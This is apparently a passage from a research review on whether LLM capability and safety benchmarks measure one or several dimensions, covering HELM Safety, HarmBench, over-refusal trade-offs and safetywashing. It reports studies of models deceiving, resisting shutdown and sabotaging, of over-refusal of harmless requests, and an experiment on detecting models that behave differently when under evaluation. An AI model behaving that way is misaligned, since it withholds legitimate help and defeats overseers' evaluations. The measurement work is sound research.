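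Estimates range from one dimension to eight. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) distinguished comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) was designed to recover several separate skills and found eight, the highest estimate. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance, and interpreted this as a sign that common benchmarks are redundant. The table also includes Kearns (2026), *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, and Zhu (2026), *One Capability or Many?*.

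| Study | Models | Tests | Rule | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | 29 | 27 | Parallel analysis | 3 |
| *From Benchmarks to Skills* | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and a variance threshold | 8 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
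| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133 | Held-out prediction | 2 |

Variance explained is the most familiar criterion, but it has no natural cut-off and depends on the size of the table. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that one component explains 73.7% of the variance on 54 agent benchmarks. But the analysis covers only eight models, which can differ in at most seven independent ways regardless of the number of benchmarks. When the study added runs with other harnesses (the software that connects a model to its task), the first component's share fell to 67.1% and the second's rose to 10.1%. The study attributes the second component to the harness, so an extra dimension does not necessarily reflect a model's abilities.

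Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning the component has more variance than a single standardised test. Parallel analysis is usually stricter. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers, each the same size as the real table, and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue exceeds 95% of the random eigenvalues in the same position. In Zhu's data, the first eigenvalue was 9.53, above the random threshold of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57.

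Chance produces much smaller eigenvalues in large samples. In a random table with 4,395 rows and 19 columns, the largest would be only about 1.1, so weaker factors can exceed the random threshold. This helps explain how Kearns could keep five factors even though the first accounted for 72% of the variance the tests shared. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) similarly found that one factor accounted for nearly 70% of the variance and that up to three factors exceeded the random threshold.

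### Good fit and good prediction

Another approach is to compare several possible structures by how well each reproduces the observed correlations. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, did this for more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. They also checked how well each structure predicted answers they had left out of the fit.

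| Structure | Misfit (RMSEA) | Prediction (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A separate ability for each benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| A separate ability for each benchmark, correlated | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general ability that acts through the benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| A general ability plus unrelated benchmark abilities (bifactor) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
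| The bifactor structure with correlated benchmark abilities | 0.04 | 0.77 |

RMSEA measures the gap between predicted and observed correlations, so lower is better. AUC is the chance that a structure gives a higher probability to a right answer than to a wrong one, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The last structure fits best but predicts poorly because it is flexible enough to fit noise in the data. When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, flexible structures still fitted well. They therefore preferred the plain bifactor structure, in which one general ability explains much of the performance and each benchmark also measures something specific to it.

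The additions were large enough to matter. Instruction-following, for example, had its own component, which depended little on model size but strongly on how developers had tuned the model. Ranking the models by the general ability alone gave an order similar to the leaderboard's (rank correlation 0.86), but only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the number of dimensions by prediction alone. They hid some known scores in their matrix, estimated them from the rest using different numbers of factors, and compared the errors. The error was smallest with two factors and rose with more. Two factors also worked best for predicting newer models' scores from structure learned on older models. Two components explained over 90% of the variance in each of the four blocks with no missing scores, but this is weaker evidence because three of those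 blocks had 11 models or fewer.

Their first factor gave every benchmark a positive weight and ranked the models much as a simple average does. Their second factor separated coding and long documents from web search and competition maths. Four of the top five models on the second factor were Claude models, which partly matches Epoch AI's finding. But Epoch AI's second component favoured agent tasks, whereas here web search by agents fell on the opposite side from Claude. Both studies found variation that general capability doesn't explain, but they agree less on what that variation represents.

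### Work tests and the general factor

Zhu tested whether the criteria agree, using data from Artificial Analysis, which runs the same tests on every model it ranks. The data covered twelve benchmarks, including four of paid or agentic work, and 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Zhu fixed the hypotheses before analysing the data, including one that the four work benchmarks form a separate factor.

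Parallel analysis kept only one factor, so that hypothesis failed. Zhu then hid each work test in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven tests, using either their plain average or three factors. The average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 81%. Using three factors instead of the average reduced the typical error from 0.474 to 0.433 standard deviations, and the 95% interval for the improvement in squared error excluded zero.

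Both results can be right, because parallel analysis tests whether a second dimension is large compared with chance, while the prediction test measures whether it improves prediction at all, and a small dimension can do that. The improvement is fragile, however, because it appeared with linear methods but reversed with methods based on decision trees, which predicted less accurately overall. The number of factors, three, was not chosen by a rule, although two, four and five factors also predicted better than the average did.

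The result also doesn't show that work is a separate ability. When Zhu hid one work test, the other three were still available as predictors, and the factors improved predictions of the eight other tests about as much as they did for the work tests. Summarizing the results in one number loses a little information about nearly every test in this set.

### What the labels tell us

If reasoning and knowledge were separate abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. Social scientists call agreement between tests of the same thing convergent validity, and weaker agreement between tests of different things discriminant validity. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked for both in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 17 of which tested capabilities. They dropped four benchmarks that no longer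 separated the models and four with formatting problems.

Reasoning and knowledge tests failed the check because they correlated about as strongly across the two labels as within them. Desai and colleagues also predicted held-out answers for pairs of tests, using either one ability for both tests or a separate ability for each. Separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.016 for two reasoning tests, 0.002 for two knowledge tests, and 0.011 for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test. A single ability therefore described the mixed pair at least as well as it described two reasoning tests. Summarisation was the only capability label that was distinct from the others.

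The way a benchmark scores answers also mattered. Across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared score format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject. When tests were compared only by whether they use a language model as judge, a shared subject no longer helped predict similar rankings. Format and subject are hard to separate here because the refusal tests with free responses also use a judge. But some dimensions in a score matrix may well come from how the benchmarks score answers.

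These results do not rule out smaller, distinct abilities, and models with the same overall capability could still differ in reasoning and knowledge. Desai and colleagues did not remove the general dimension before comparing the tests, and they acknowledge that it may drive the correlations.

### Correlation without a common ability

A dominant factor can also appear when the tests have no ability in common. Suppose ten tests measure unrelated abilities, and developers improve each of them by 10 points a year. Models of the same date differ on each test by a standard deviation of 5 points, independently of the other tests. If releases are spread evenly over T years, the correlation between any two tests is

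r = (10²T²/12) / (10²T²/12 + 5²)

The first part, 10²T²/12, is the variance that comes from the shared trend.

| Period of releases | Correlation between tests | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.84 | 86% |
| 1 year | 0.25 | 33% |
| 6 months | 0.08 | 17% |

The abilities are equally unrelated in all three rows, but a table of models released over four years would still look like strong evidence for a single ability.

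In Zhu's real data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. When Zhu removed the date trend from every test and repeated the analysis, the leading factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the sample was too small to establish that there was a real drop. Parallel analysis still kept one factor, so the trend doesn't seem to fully explain the leading factor. The adjustment may also remove too much, because if there is one real ability that improves every year, subtracting the trend removes part of it.

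Kearns looked at model size instead, using 19 tasks that ranged from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm. Controlling for the number of parameters lowered the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns then fitted a statistical model in which size influences several abilities and scores follow a logistic curve. The dominant factor split into three, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, and Kearns concluded that the original factor was largely a proxy for size.

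The thesis's own comparison casts doubt on that conclusion. A version with the logistic curve but without size split the factor almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so the split seems to result mostly from the curve. Kearns's structure predicted held-out tasks slightly better than PCA did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Shared ancestry is another possible cause. Many entries on open leaderboards are fine-tuned or merged versions of a few base models, so 4,000 rows contain far fewer than 4,000 independent cases. If one base model happened to have good training data for both history and chemistry, and another had poor data for both, their descendants would inherit these patterns and make the two subjects look related. *PhyloLM* (2024) used models' responses to code and maths prompts to estimate how closely the models were related. These estimates predicted about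 48% of the variation between models' benchmark scores.

Near-copies of the same model do not explain the dominant factor in Zhu's data. If they did, keeping only one row for each base model should have lowered the factor's share, but the share rose from 74.5% to 90.2%. Different base models can still share training data or methods, so this check doesn't exclude every effect of models being related.

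The hardest explanation to test is that developers train for the same benchmarks. Epoch AI's essay on Claudiness describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want every ability. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced maths.

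### Looking only at the best models

Knowing that this month's leading models all beat models from 2022 doesn't help someone choose among them. Yet Epoch AI's data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Another benchmark in the collection covers only models released since December 2024, a period short enough that benchmarks may rank the models differently.

Measurement error accounts for more of the difference in scores when models are close together, so weaker correlations among the best models would not prove that they have several separate abilities. Suppose two tests measure exactly the same ability, each with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the tests correlate at 0.98. Among leading models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the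 tests correlate at only 0.69. An analyst who restricts the sample to leading models needs repeated runs to separate real differences in ability from noise.

Existing evidence doesn't show the general factor disappearing in recent data. In Zhu's July 2026 snapshot, the tests had an average rank correlation of 0.79, though the models still differed enough in age for release date to matter. Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for models from before and after October 2024, and their main findings held in both groups. Neither study separately analyzes the few highest-scoring models, for which a buyer most needs to know whether one number is enough.

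### Adding people to the scale

The number of dimensions also depends on who takes the tests. An extension of the ECI from one ability to four included people with different levels of expertise. Most people do almost perfectly on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI, while skilled people without the right specialist training score about 22% on GPQA Diamond, which is worse than guessing. Many models do better on GPQA Diamond than on the puzzles. A single scale cannot fit both patterns, even if it describes the differences among models quite well.

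The extension's four abilities were solving unfamiliar puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, work as an agent, and answering older sets of questions. This four-ability model predicted left-out scores much better than a single-ability model did. But only 6% of its score matrix was filled, and repeated fits found different sets of abilities. They consistently found one set only with the added assumptions that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models in a family tend to improve. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The results show that one dimension is too few to describe people and models together, but the evidence for exactly four is much weaker.

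Missing scores may also explain why the fourth ability appears as a separate dimension. The tests that define it most clearly have no scores from leading models, because researchers stopped running them once older models scored about 90%. Giving these tests to current models would help show whether they measure a distinct ability or only group together because they are old.

### Predicting new kinds of task

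A more decisive test would use a kind of task that played no part in building the scale. Researchers could use existing benchmarks to estimate each model's position on one dimension and on several, then run all the models on the new task. They would use half of the models to learn how the new scores relate to each set of estimates, then predict the scores of the other half. If the models were of similar age, shared progress could not account for most of the predictive accuracy. An easier version would hide a whole category of existing tests at once, which Zhu names as a sharper test that the study did not run.

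Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether it correlates with general capability. This is difficult because outsiders can't see a model's training data, so they don't know what is unusual for it. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also get more attention, so a collection of tests with surprising results may exaggerate how often general capability fails to predict scores.

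Successful prediction would justify using one number for that purpose, but it would not show that one ability causes all the scores, because developers might have prepared for the new task too. A developer could test the cause more directly by training copies of the same model, each on a different kind of task, and measuring every copy on all the kinds. Large gains on tasks a copy was not trained on would favour the deep explanation, while gains only on the kind it was trained on would favour the contingent one.

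## Whether safety benchmarks share a common dimension

Capability benchmarks mostly rank models in similar orders, so there is some basis for summarizing capability in a single number. Safety benchmarks agree much less, even when they are meant to test the same thing. Desai and colleagues compared 56 benchmarks, including 39 safety tests that they sorted under seven labels such as refusal, bias and privacy. The correlation between two refusal tests, or two bias tests, was often near zero or negative. When the researchers predicted held-out answers for pairs of tests with the same label, estimating a separate ability for each test instead of one for the pair raised the AUC by 0.032 for safety tests and by only 0.012 for capability tests.

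Weak agreement between tests doesn't prove that they are bad, because a label like "bias" may cover several largely unrelated behaviours. Two studies from 2026 use item response theory to find out what safety scores have in common, one across eight benchmarks and the other within a single benchmark.

### Eight benchmarks and three factors

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the two-parameter curve to each of their eight benchmarks separately, which gave every model eight ability estimates. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results, allowing the factors to correlate.

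One factor explained 47% of the variance, compared with about 70% in several studies of capability tests. The one-factor solution also fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32 (0.06 or less usually counts as a close fit). Two factors explained 69% of the variance and three explained 77%. The researchers chose three factors and named them after the content of the tests.

| Factor | Benchmark | What it rewards | How it scores responses |
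|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| | SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model |
| | AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| | OR-Bench-Hard (opposite sign) | Answering harmless requests | Language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Text-similarity model |
| | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier |
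| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Phrase matching |
| | Health-ORSC | Handling potential harm in health questions | Phrase matching |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so they rank the models almost identically. Both correlate at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, since models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Refusal strictness has almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01) but a fairly strong one with contextual harm (0.65).

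Desai and colleagues found the same trade-off in their data. Of all the pairs of labels, refusal and over-refusal gained the most from being modeled with separate abilities, which raised AUC by 0.062. Part of that increase occurs because a model with one shared ability can't represent scores that rise on one test as they fall on the other.

### How an average treats the trade-off

Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, and only OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless ones. Suppose a developer makes a model more cautious, so that it gains 5 points on each of the five and loses 20 points on OR-Bench-Hard. If the other two scores stay the same, the plain average of all eight changes by

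(5 × 5 − 20) / 8 ≈ +0.6

The model's safety score rises even though it now refuses another fifth of the harmless requests. If the index had one test of each kind, the same change would lower the average by 7.5 points.

An average can also cancel a trait. If two standardised scores have a correlation of r, the standard deviation of their average is

√((1 + r) / 2)

For HarmBench and SORRY-Bench this is 0.97, so models' averages vary about as much as their scores on either test. For HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard it is only 0.39, so two models that differ greatly in strictness can get nearly the same average.

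Cancelling out strictness can be useful because the remaining differences between models partly reflect how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which is what most users want. But those differences are smaller, so measurement error makes up a larger share of them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 25 well-chosen items to predict models' rankings on a combination of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.79 when the combination used the original scores and 0.96 when it used reversed OR-Bench-Hard scores, so the version that rewards refusing everything is easier to measure.

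The trade-off holds on average across models, but an individual model can improve on both sides of it, as OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) introduces a Chinese-language safety benchmark and compares four models on it. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and MiniMax-M2.5 gave far fewer unsafe answers than DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5. The two safer models also refused more often than DeepSeek-V3.2, but refusal rates alone did not explain the safety ranking.

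Evaluators can design tests that distinguish refusing harmful prompts from refusing everything. FORTRESS, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless counterpart and reports a separate score for each type. Paired prompts would also allow a stricter single score, the share of pairs in which the model refuses the harmful prompt and answers the harmless one. A model that refuses everything would score zero, and one that refuses 90% of the harmful prompts and answers 60% of the harmless ones would score between 50% and 60%.

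### How firm the three factors are

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that there are at least two dimensions, but they can't clearly tell from their data whether there are two or three. One version of parallel analysis supports three factors and another supports two. They also fitted multidimensional curves directly to the individual responses, and two dimensions scored best on a criterion that penalises extra parameters.

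Two of the three factors are based on only two benchmarks each. In a simple factor model, the correlation between two tests of the same factor is the product of their loadings, which measure how strongly each test reflects the factor. One correlation isn't enough to determine two loadings. AdvBench and Health-ORSC, for example, correlate at 0.58, which could come from loadings of 0.76 and 0.76 or of 0.60 and 0.97. A third test of the same factor would give three correlations to determine three loadings. Without one, the analysis has to rely on the two tests' weaker correlations with the rest of the set.

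Some results also fit the factors' names poorly. Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests, yet it belongs to the truthfulness factor. AHB and TruthfulQA correlate at −0.56, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that refusal strictness and truthfulness are unrelated, unless AHB also measures something negatively correlated with truthfulness. In a plain-language summary, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that they "eyeballed" the names and that the names need more validation.

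Another possible explanation is that the factors reflect how the benchmarks are scored, since they divide the benchmarks by scoring method at least as neatly as by subject. The table shows that all four benchmarks in the refusal factor use a language model to score responses, both in the contextual-harm factor use phrase matching, and both in the truthfulness factor use smaller specialised models.

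Phrase matching could create a common factor because it depends on wording. It can miss a refusal in unusual words and count an apology followed by full instructions as a refusal. A model's usual phrasing would then affect its AdvBench and Health-ORSC scores in the same way. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't discuss this possibility.

Other data make it plausible. Desai and colleagues found that a multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests, whatever their subject, rather than with free-response refusal tests. They also found that scores for racial and gender bias from one benchmark agreed more closely than scores for the same kind of bias from two different benchmarks. The link between refusal and over-refusal is harder to explain this way, since it appeared in both studies and over-refusal tests exist because refusal tests reward excessive caution.

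### How HELM Safety is built

The other study examines HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *HELM Safety* because developers were reporting different safety tests, which made their models hard to compare. They ran 24 models on five benchmarks that cover violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception.

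BBQ, a test of social bias, uses multiple-choice questions with known answers. On the other four benchmarks, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B each rate the response, and HELM averages their ratings. Kaiyom and colleagues picked these judges partly because other models often refused to rate responses. On one set of harmful answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed only 73% of the judgements. The overall score is the unweighted mean of the five benchmark scores and ranges from 0 to 1, with higher scores being safer.

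The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists the leaderboard's results from November 2025. The table shows four of the six models.

| Benchmark | What it contains | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Requests for harmful content or copyrighted text | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Short, obviously harmful requests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
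| AnthropicRedTeam | Attacks from human testers | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| XSTest | Harmless requests that sound dangerous, with harmful lookalikes | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| BBQ | Questions that invite stereotypes | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| **Average** | | **0.98** | **0.97** | **0.91** | **0.84** |

Each benchmark has a weight of one fifth, but HarmBench largely determines the ranking, so the average mostly reflects HarmBench scores rather than safety broadly. HarmBench accounts for about four fifths of GPT-5's lead over Grok 4 and nearly all of GPT-5's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

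Even that score covers less than the original HarmBench tests. HarmBench's creators wrapped its requests in 16 attack methods, but according to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, a database entry on these results, HELM gives models the requests directly. When Kaiyom and colleagues added one kind of automated attack for a small group of models, scores fell by about 26% on average. GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped from 0.63 to 0.28, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped only from 0.98 to 0.88.

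Kaiyom and colleagues warned at the launch that high scores meant the suite might be saturated and that it needed harder tests. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* states that the leaderboard's software entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, which makes a major overhaul less likely.

### Inside HarmBench

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether HELM Safety measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of its five benchmarks could plausibly measure this, counting only the harmful half of XSTest's pairs. They used the June 2026 results for 81 models and counted a response as a pass only if both judges gave it full marks. Three of the four benchmarks were saturated, with average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94. HarmBench had a pass rate of 0.67, so they analysed its 398 usable items.

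HarmBench has three types of item. The 199 standard items ask for something harmful directly, the 99 contextual items place the request in a longer scenario, and the 100 copyright items ask for protected text. The researchers fitted several structures to 80% of the responses and used them to predict the remaining 20%, repeating this with five random splits.

They measured accuracy by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that a structure gave to what happened. Perfect predictions have a log-loss of 0. The last column below converts each log-loss into the typical value of p (the geometric mean). The first row is a simple baseline.

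| Structure | Log-loss | Typical probability of the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| A 67% chance of passing for every response | 0.634 | 53% |
| One dimension, two-parameter curve | 0.470 | 63% |
| One dimension, equal discriminations | 0.330 | 72% |
| One dimension, with a minimum chance of passing | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two unnamed dimensions | 0.287 | 75% |
| Three dimensions, one for each type of item | 0.258 | 77% |
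| Seven dimensions, one for each subject | 0.255 | 77% |

The drop from 0.470 to 0.258 exaggerates the case against one dimension. The two-parameter curve includes the curve with equal discriminations as a special case, so it should fit the training data at least as well. The published figures imply that it fitted much worse, so the fitting procedure probably did not find the best solution. The fairer comparison is between 0.322 and 0.258. That difference is smaller, but all five splits favoured three dimensions. Stewart and colleagues prefer three dimensions over seven because the extra four barely improve prediction.

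Much of the difference seems to come from the copyright items. Ability on standard items correlates with ability on contextual items at 0.785, while ability on copyright items correlates with these at only 0.451 and 0.603. The researchers suggest that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training, whereas the other items depend on how readily it refuses.

Without HarmBench's copyright items, a two-dimensional model still predicted results better than a one-dimensional model in every split, but the gain was small. Log-loss fell from 0.293 to 0.278, and the typical probability given to the actual result rose from about 75% to 76%. The remaining items therefore come close to measuring one thing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues kept 296 HarmBench items, so they apparently left out the copyright ones. That may help explain the high correlation they found between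 HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

A single dimension can also predict responses well while missing real differences between models. Stanford AIMS fitted one dimension with equal discriminations to the same HELM data and reached an AUC of 0.924 on held-out responses. Much of that accuracy comes from knowing which items are easy and which models refuse often. Models with equal totals could still fail on different types of item.

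### Comparing developers

If HarmBench measured one tendency, two models with the same strength of that tendency should have the same chance of passing any given item, no matter who built them. An item shows differential item functioning when models from different developers have different chances of passing it, even though their estimated strength of the tendency is equal. One developer's models can score much higher overall than another's without any item showing this difference.

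Stewart and colleagues compared 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic. They divided the models into three bands by estimated refusal ability and, for each item, compared the two developers within each band. The common odds ratio combines the bands:

odds ratio = Σ(AD / N) / Σ(BC / N)

A and B are the numbers of OpenAI models in a band that pass and fail the item, C and D are the corresponding numbers for Anthropic, and N is the total number of models from both. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Suppose in a single band, 6 OpenAI models pass and 2 fail, while 2 Anthropic models pass and 2 fail. The odds of passing are 3 to 1 for OpenAI and 1 to 1 for Anthropic, so the ratio is 3.

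With so few models, large ratios can arise by chance. The researchers therefore simulated 5,000 sets of responses in which the developer made no difference and recorded the most extreme result in each. They flagged an item only if its actual result was more extreme than 95% of these. When they matched models on the full HarmBench scale, 13 of the 398 items were flagged. When they matched models separately on standard, contextual and copyright items, only one was still flagged.

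A combined scale can produce such flags. In an invented example, one model passes 95% of the 199 standard items and 60% of the 100 copyright items, while another passes 85% and 80%. Each passes about 249 items in total, but the second is more likely to pass a typical copyright item. If the two models came from different developers and were typical of them, many copyright items would seem to favour the second developer. Separate scales remove this effect because the two models no longer count as equal on copyright.

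Stewart and colleagues don't claim that this fully explains their result. A separate scale can also hide a real difference between developers, because the items being tested help set the scale. Models from the same developer are also not independent cases. When the researchers grouped items by subject instead, two cybercrime items still differed between the developers.

They also compared 48 closed models with 33 open ones. The closed models refuse far more, and they passed 78% of items while the open ones passed 51%. But no item was flagged as working differently for the two groups, so the items seem to measure both in much the same way.

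### Deception and agents

Neither study includes a test of whether a model deceives its user or misbehaves while using tools. HELM Safety lists deception among its risks, but its prompts mostly test whether a model helps someone deceive others. TruthfulQA doesn't test for deception either, since a model that repeats a common falsehood may not have learned the correct answer. *DecepEval* (2026) uses the term deception only when a model has the correct information and misleads because the situation gives it a reason to. It adds that deception depends on context and that most existing tests use a narrow range of situations.

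The best evidence for a single dimension comes from *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), which tested 24 models in 904 scenarios, many of them conversations in which a simulated user increases the pressure. The scenarios covered 37 behaviours, including deception, manipulation, resistance to shutdown and long-term sabotage. About 95% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, and the first component explained 60.2% of the variance, compared with 7.8% for the second. Parallel analysis kept only one component, and strategic deception had the highest loading on it, at 0.963.

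The scoring method may have contributed to this agreement. A single language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated every conversation from 1 to 5, and a model's general style may have raised its ratings on every behaviour. In a check on 50 scenarios, the judge's ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average human rating. But when the judge and the human raters listed which failures had occurred, their lists hardly overlapped (0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the judge may have reached similar ratings for different reasons.

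The top rating also required a response to be both appropriate and helpful. Because such a rating doesn't reward needless refusal, it is less likely to show the trade-off between HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard, which each reward one extreme. Ratings of overall conduct can therefore rise together, which could explain part of the conflict between the studies.

Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading (−0.113). Petrova and Burden suggest that it may conflict with general alignment, but with only 24 models, a value this small is indistinguishable from zero. They also caution that they had fewer models than behaviours, and that developers may train for many kinds of good conduct at once. Their general factor has a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, so some of it may reflect capability.

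Tests of agents show no such agreement. *Safety, or Just Capability?* compares R-Judge and AgentHarm, two broad agent-safety benchmarks. Their rankings of 18 models had a correlation of 0.02, though with so few models the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. Across only seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. AgentHarm agreed much better with a jailbreak test, with a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge. Both count how often a model complies with harmful requests, so their agreement is little evidence about other kinds of safety.

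*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks and checks whether different aspects of agent safety rank models alike. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.10. With a p-value of 0.94, this result gives no evidence of agreement but doesn't rule it out. The paper also notes that the field mostly tests outside threats, such as malicious instructions, and pays less attention to risks from the agent itself.

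### Unusual patterns of answers

All these correlations depend on models behaving normally during tests. A fitted scale allows a partial check because it predicts which items a model of a given ability should pass. A model that fails easy items but passes hard ones may not be behaving normally, even if its total score is ordinary.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be extra cautious when under evaluation, either on every item or only on some. They then checked for unusual patterns, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models. This check caught at least 80% of the cases where a model changed its behaviour on only some items, under every version of the instructions. It caught only 35% of the cases where the change applied to every item, because such a model looks like an ordinary one with a different ability. Comparing the new ability estimate with an older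 one caught 84% of these every-item cases. The researchers warn that models trained to hide the change could be harder to detect.

The method also depends on the number of dimensions. A model that is unusually careful about copyright but lax elsewhere could look suspicious on a one-dimensional HarmBench scale even if it isn't trying to mislead. The researchers avoided this problem by using only the standard items.

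### Separating behaviour from scoring

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published a framework for this kind of dispute. Researchers using it measure every trait with every method. If a trait is real, two tests of it that use different methods should agree more than tests of different traits that share a method. Desai and colleagues could apply the framework only in part, because existing benchmarks don't vary subject and format systematically.

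As a first step, researchers could score the existing AdvBench and Health-ORSC responses with a language model, score the existing HarmBench responses by phrase matching, and repeat the factor analysis. If AdvBench then grouped with the other refusal tests, the contextual harm factor would look like a product of the scoring. If it still grouped with Health-ORSC, researchers could have more confidence in that factor.

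The larger experiment would test the same models for refusal, over-refusal, truthfulness, deception and agent behaviour. Each behaviour would need several tests and at least two independent scoring methods, such as different language models and human raters. Researchers would then hide the scores for one behaviour at a time and predict them from the others. If one dimension predicted the hidden scores as well as several did, a single safety index would have an empirical basis. If refusal scores did not predict deception scores, a refusal test could not replace a deception test, however the index was weighted.

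Such an experiment would need many more models than the current studies of deception and agents have used. Detecting a true correlation of 0.3 with 80% reliability takes about 85 independent models.

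## Whether safety scores mainly track capability

A safety index can rise from one generation of models to the next even if no developer has worked on safety. More capable models know more and reason better, so they score higher on any test that depends on knowledge or reasoning, including some labelled as safety tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use that term for presenting such gains as progress on safety, and propose a way to check for it.

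### Correlating safety with capability

The study covers 26 open chat models, from Qwen-1.5 0.5B to Falcon 180B. The researchers ran PCA on the models' scores on twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU, MATH and GSM8K. The first principal component explained 70.8% of the variance, and they used each model's position on it as the model's capability score. They then oriented every safety benchmark so that higher scores meant safer models, and calculated the rank correlation between each benchmark and the capability score.

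Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.40 (which they write as 40%) as low. For comparison, they note that the capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.675 on average. The twelve capability benchmarks' correlations with PC1 range from 0.615 to 0.897, although these are somewhat inflated because PC1 is computed from these same benchmarks.

| Area | Test | Correlation with capability |
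|---|---|---|
| Alignment | MT-Bench (quality of conversation) | 0.787 |
| | Chatbot Arena (users' votes) | 0.621 |
| Ethics | ETHICS (recognising what is wrong) | 0.822 |
| | Machiavelli (conduct in text games) | −0.499 |
| | Sycophancy (repeating the user's opinion) | −0.668 |
| Bias | BBQ, questions with enough information | 0.768 |
| | BBQ, questions with too little information | −0.373 |
| | CrowS-Pairs (stereotyped sentences) | 0.285 |
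| | Discrim-Eval (decisions about people) | 0.332 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.812 |
| Calibration | Brier score | 0.955 |
| | Root-mean-square calibration error | 0.201 |
| Robustness | ANLI (deliberately tricky text) | 0.815 |
| | Jailbreaks written by people | −0.314 |
| | GCG (jailbreaks found by computer search) | −0.284 |
| Hazardous knowledge | WMDP, biology | −0.875 |
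| | WMDP, chemistry | −0.811 |
| | WMDP, cybersecurity | −0.860 |

The two calibration results use MMLU accuracy instead of PC1. Correlations with training compute, which the researchers could estimate for 21 of the models, were mostly similar. TruthfulQA's correlation was 0.831, for example, so its link to capability doesn't depend on the choice of the twelve benchmarks.

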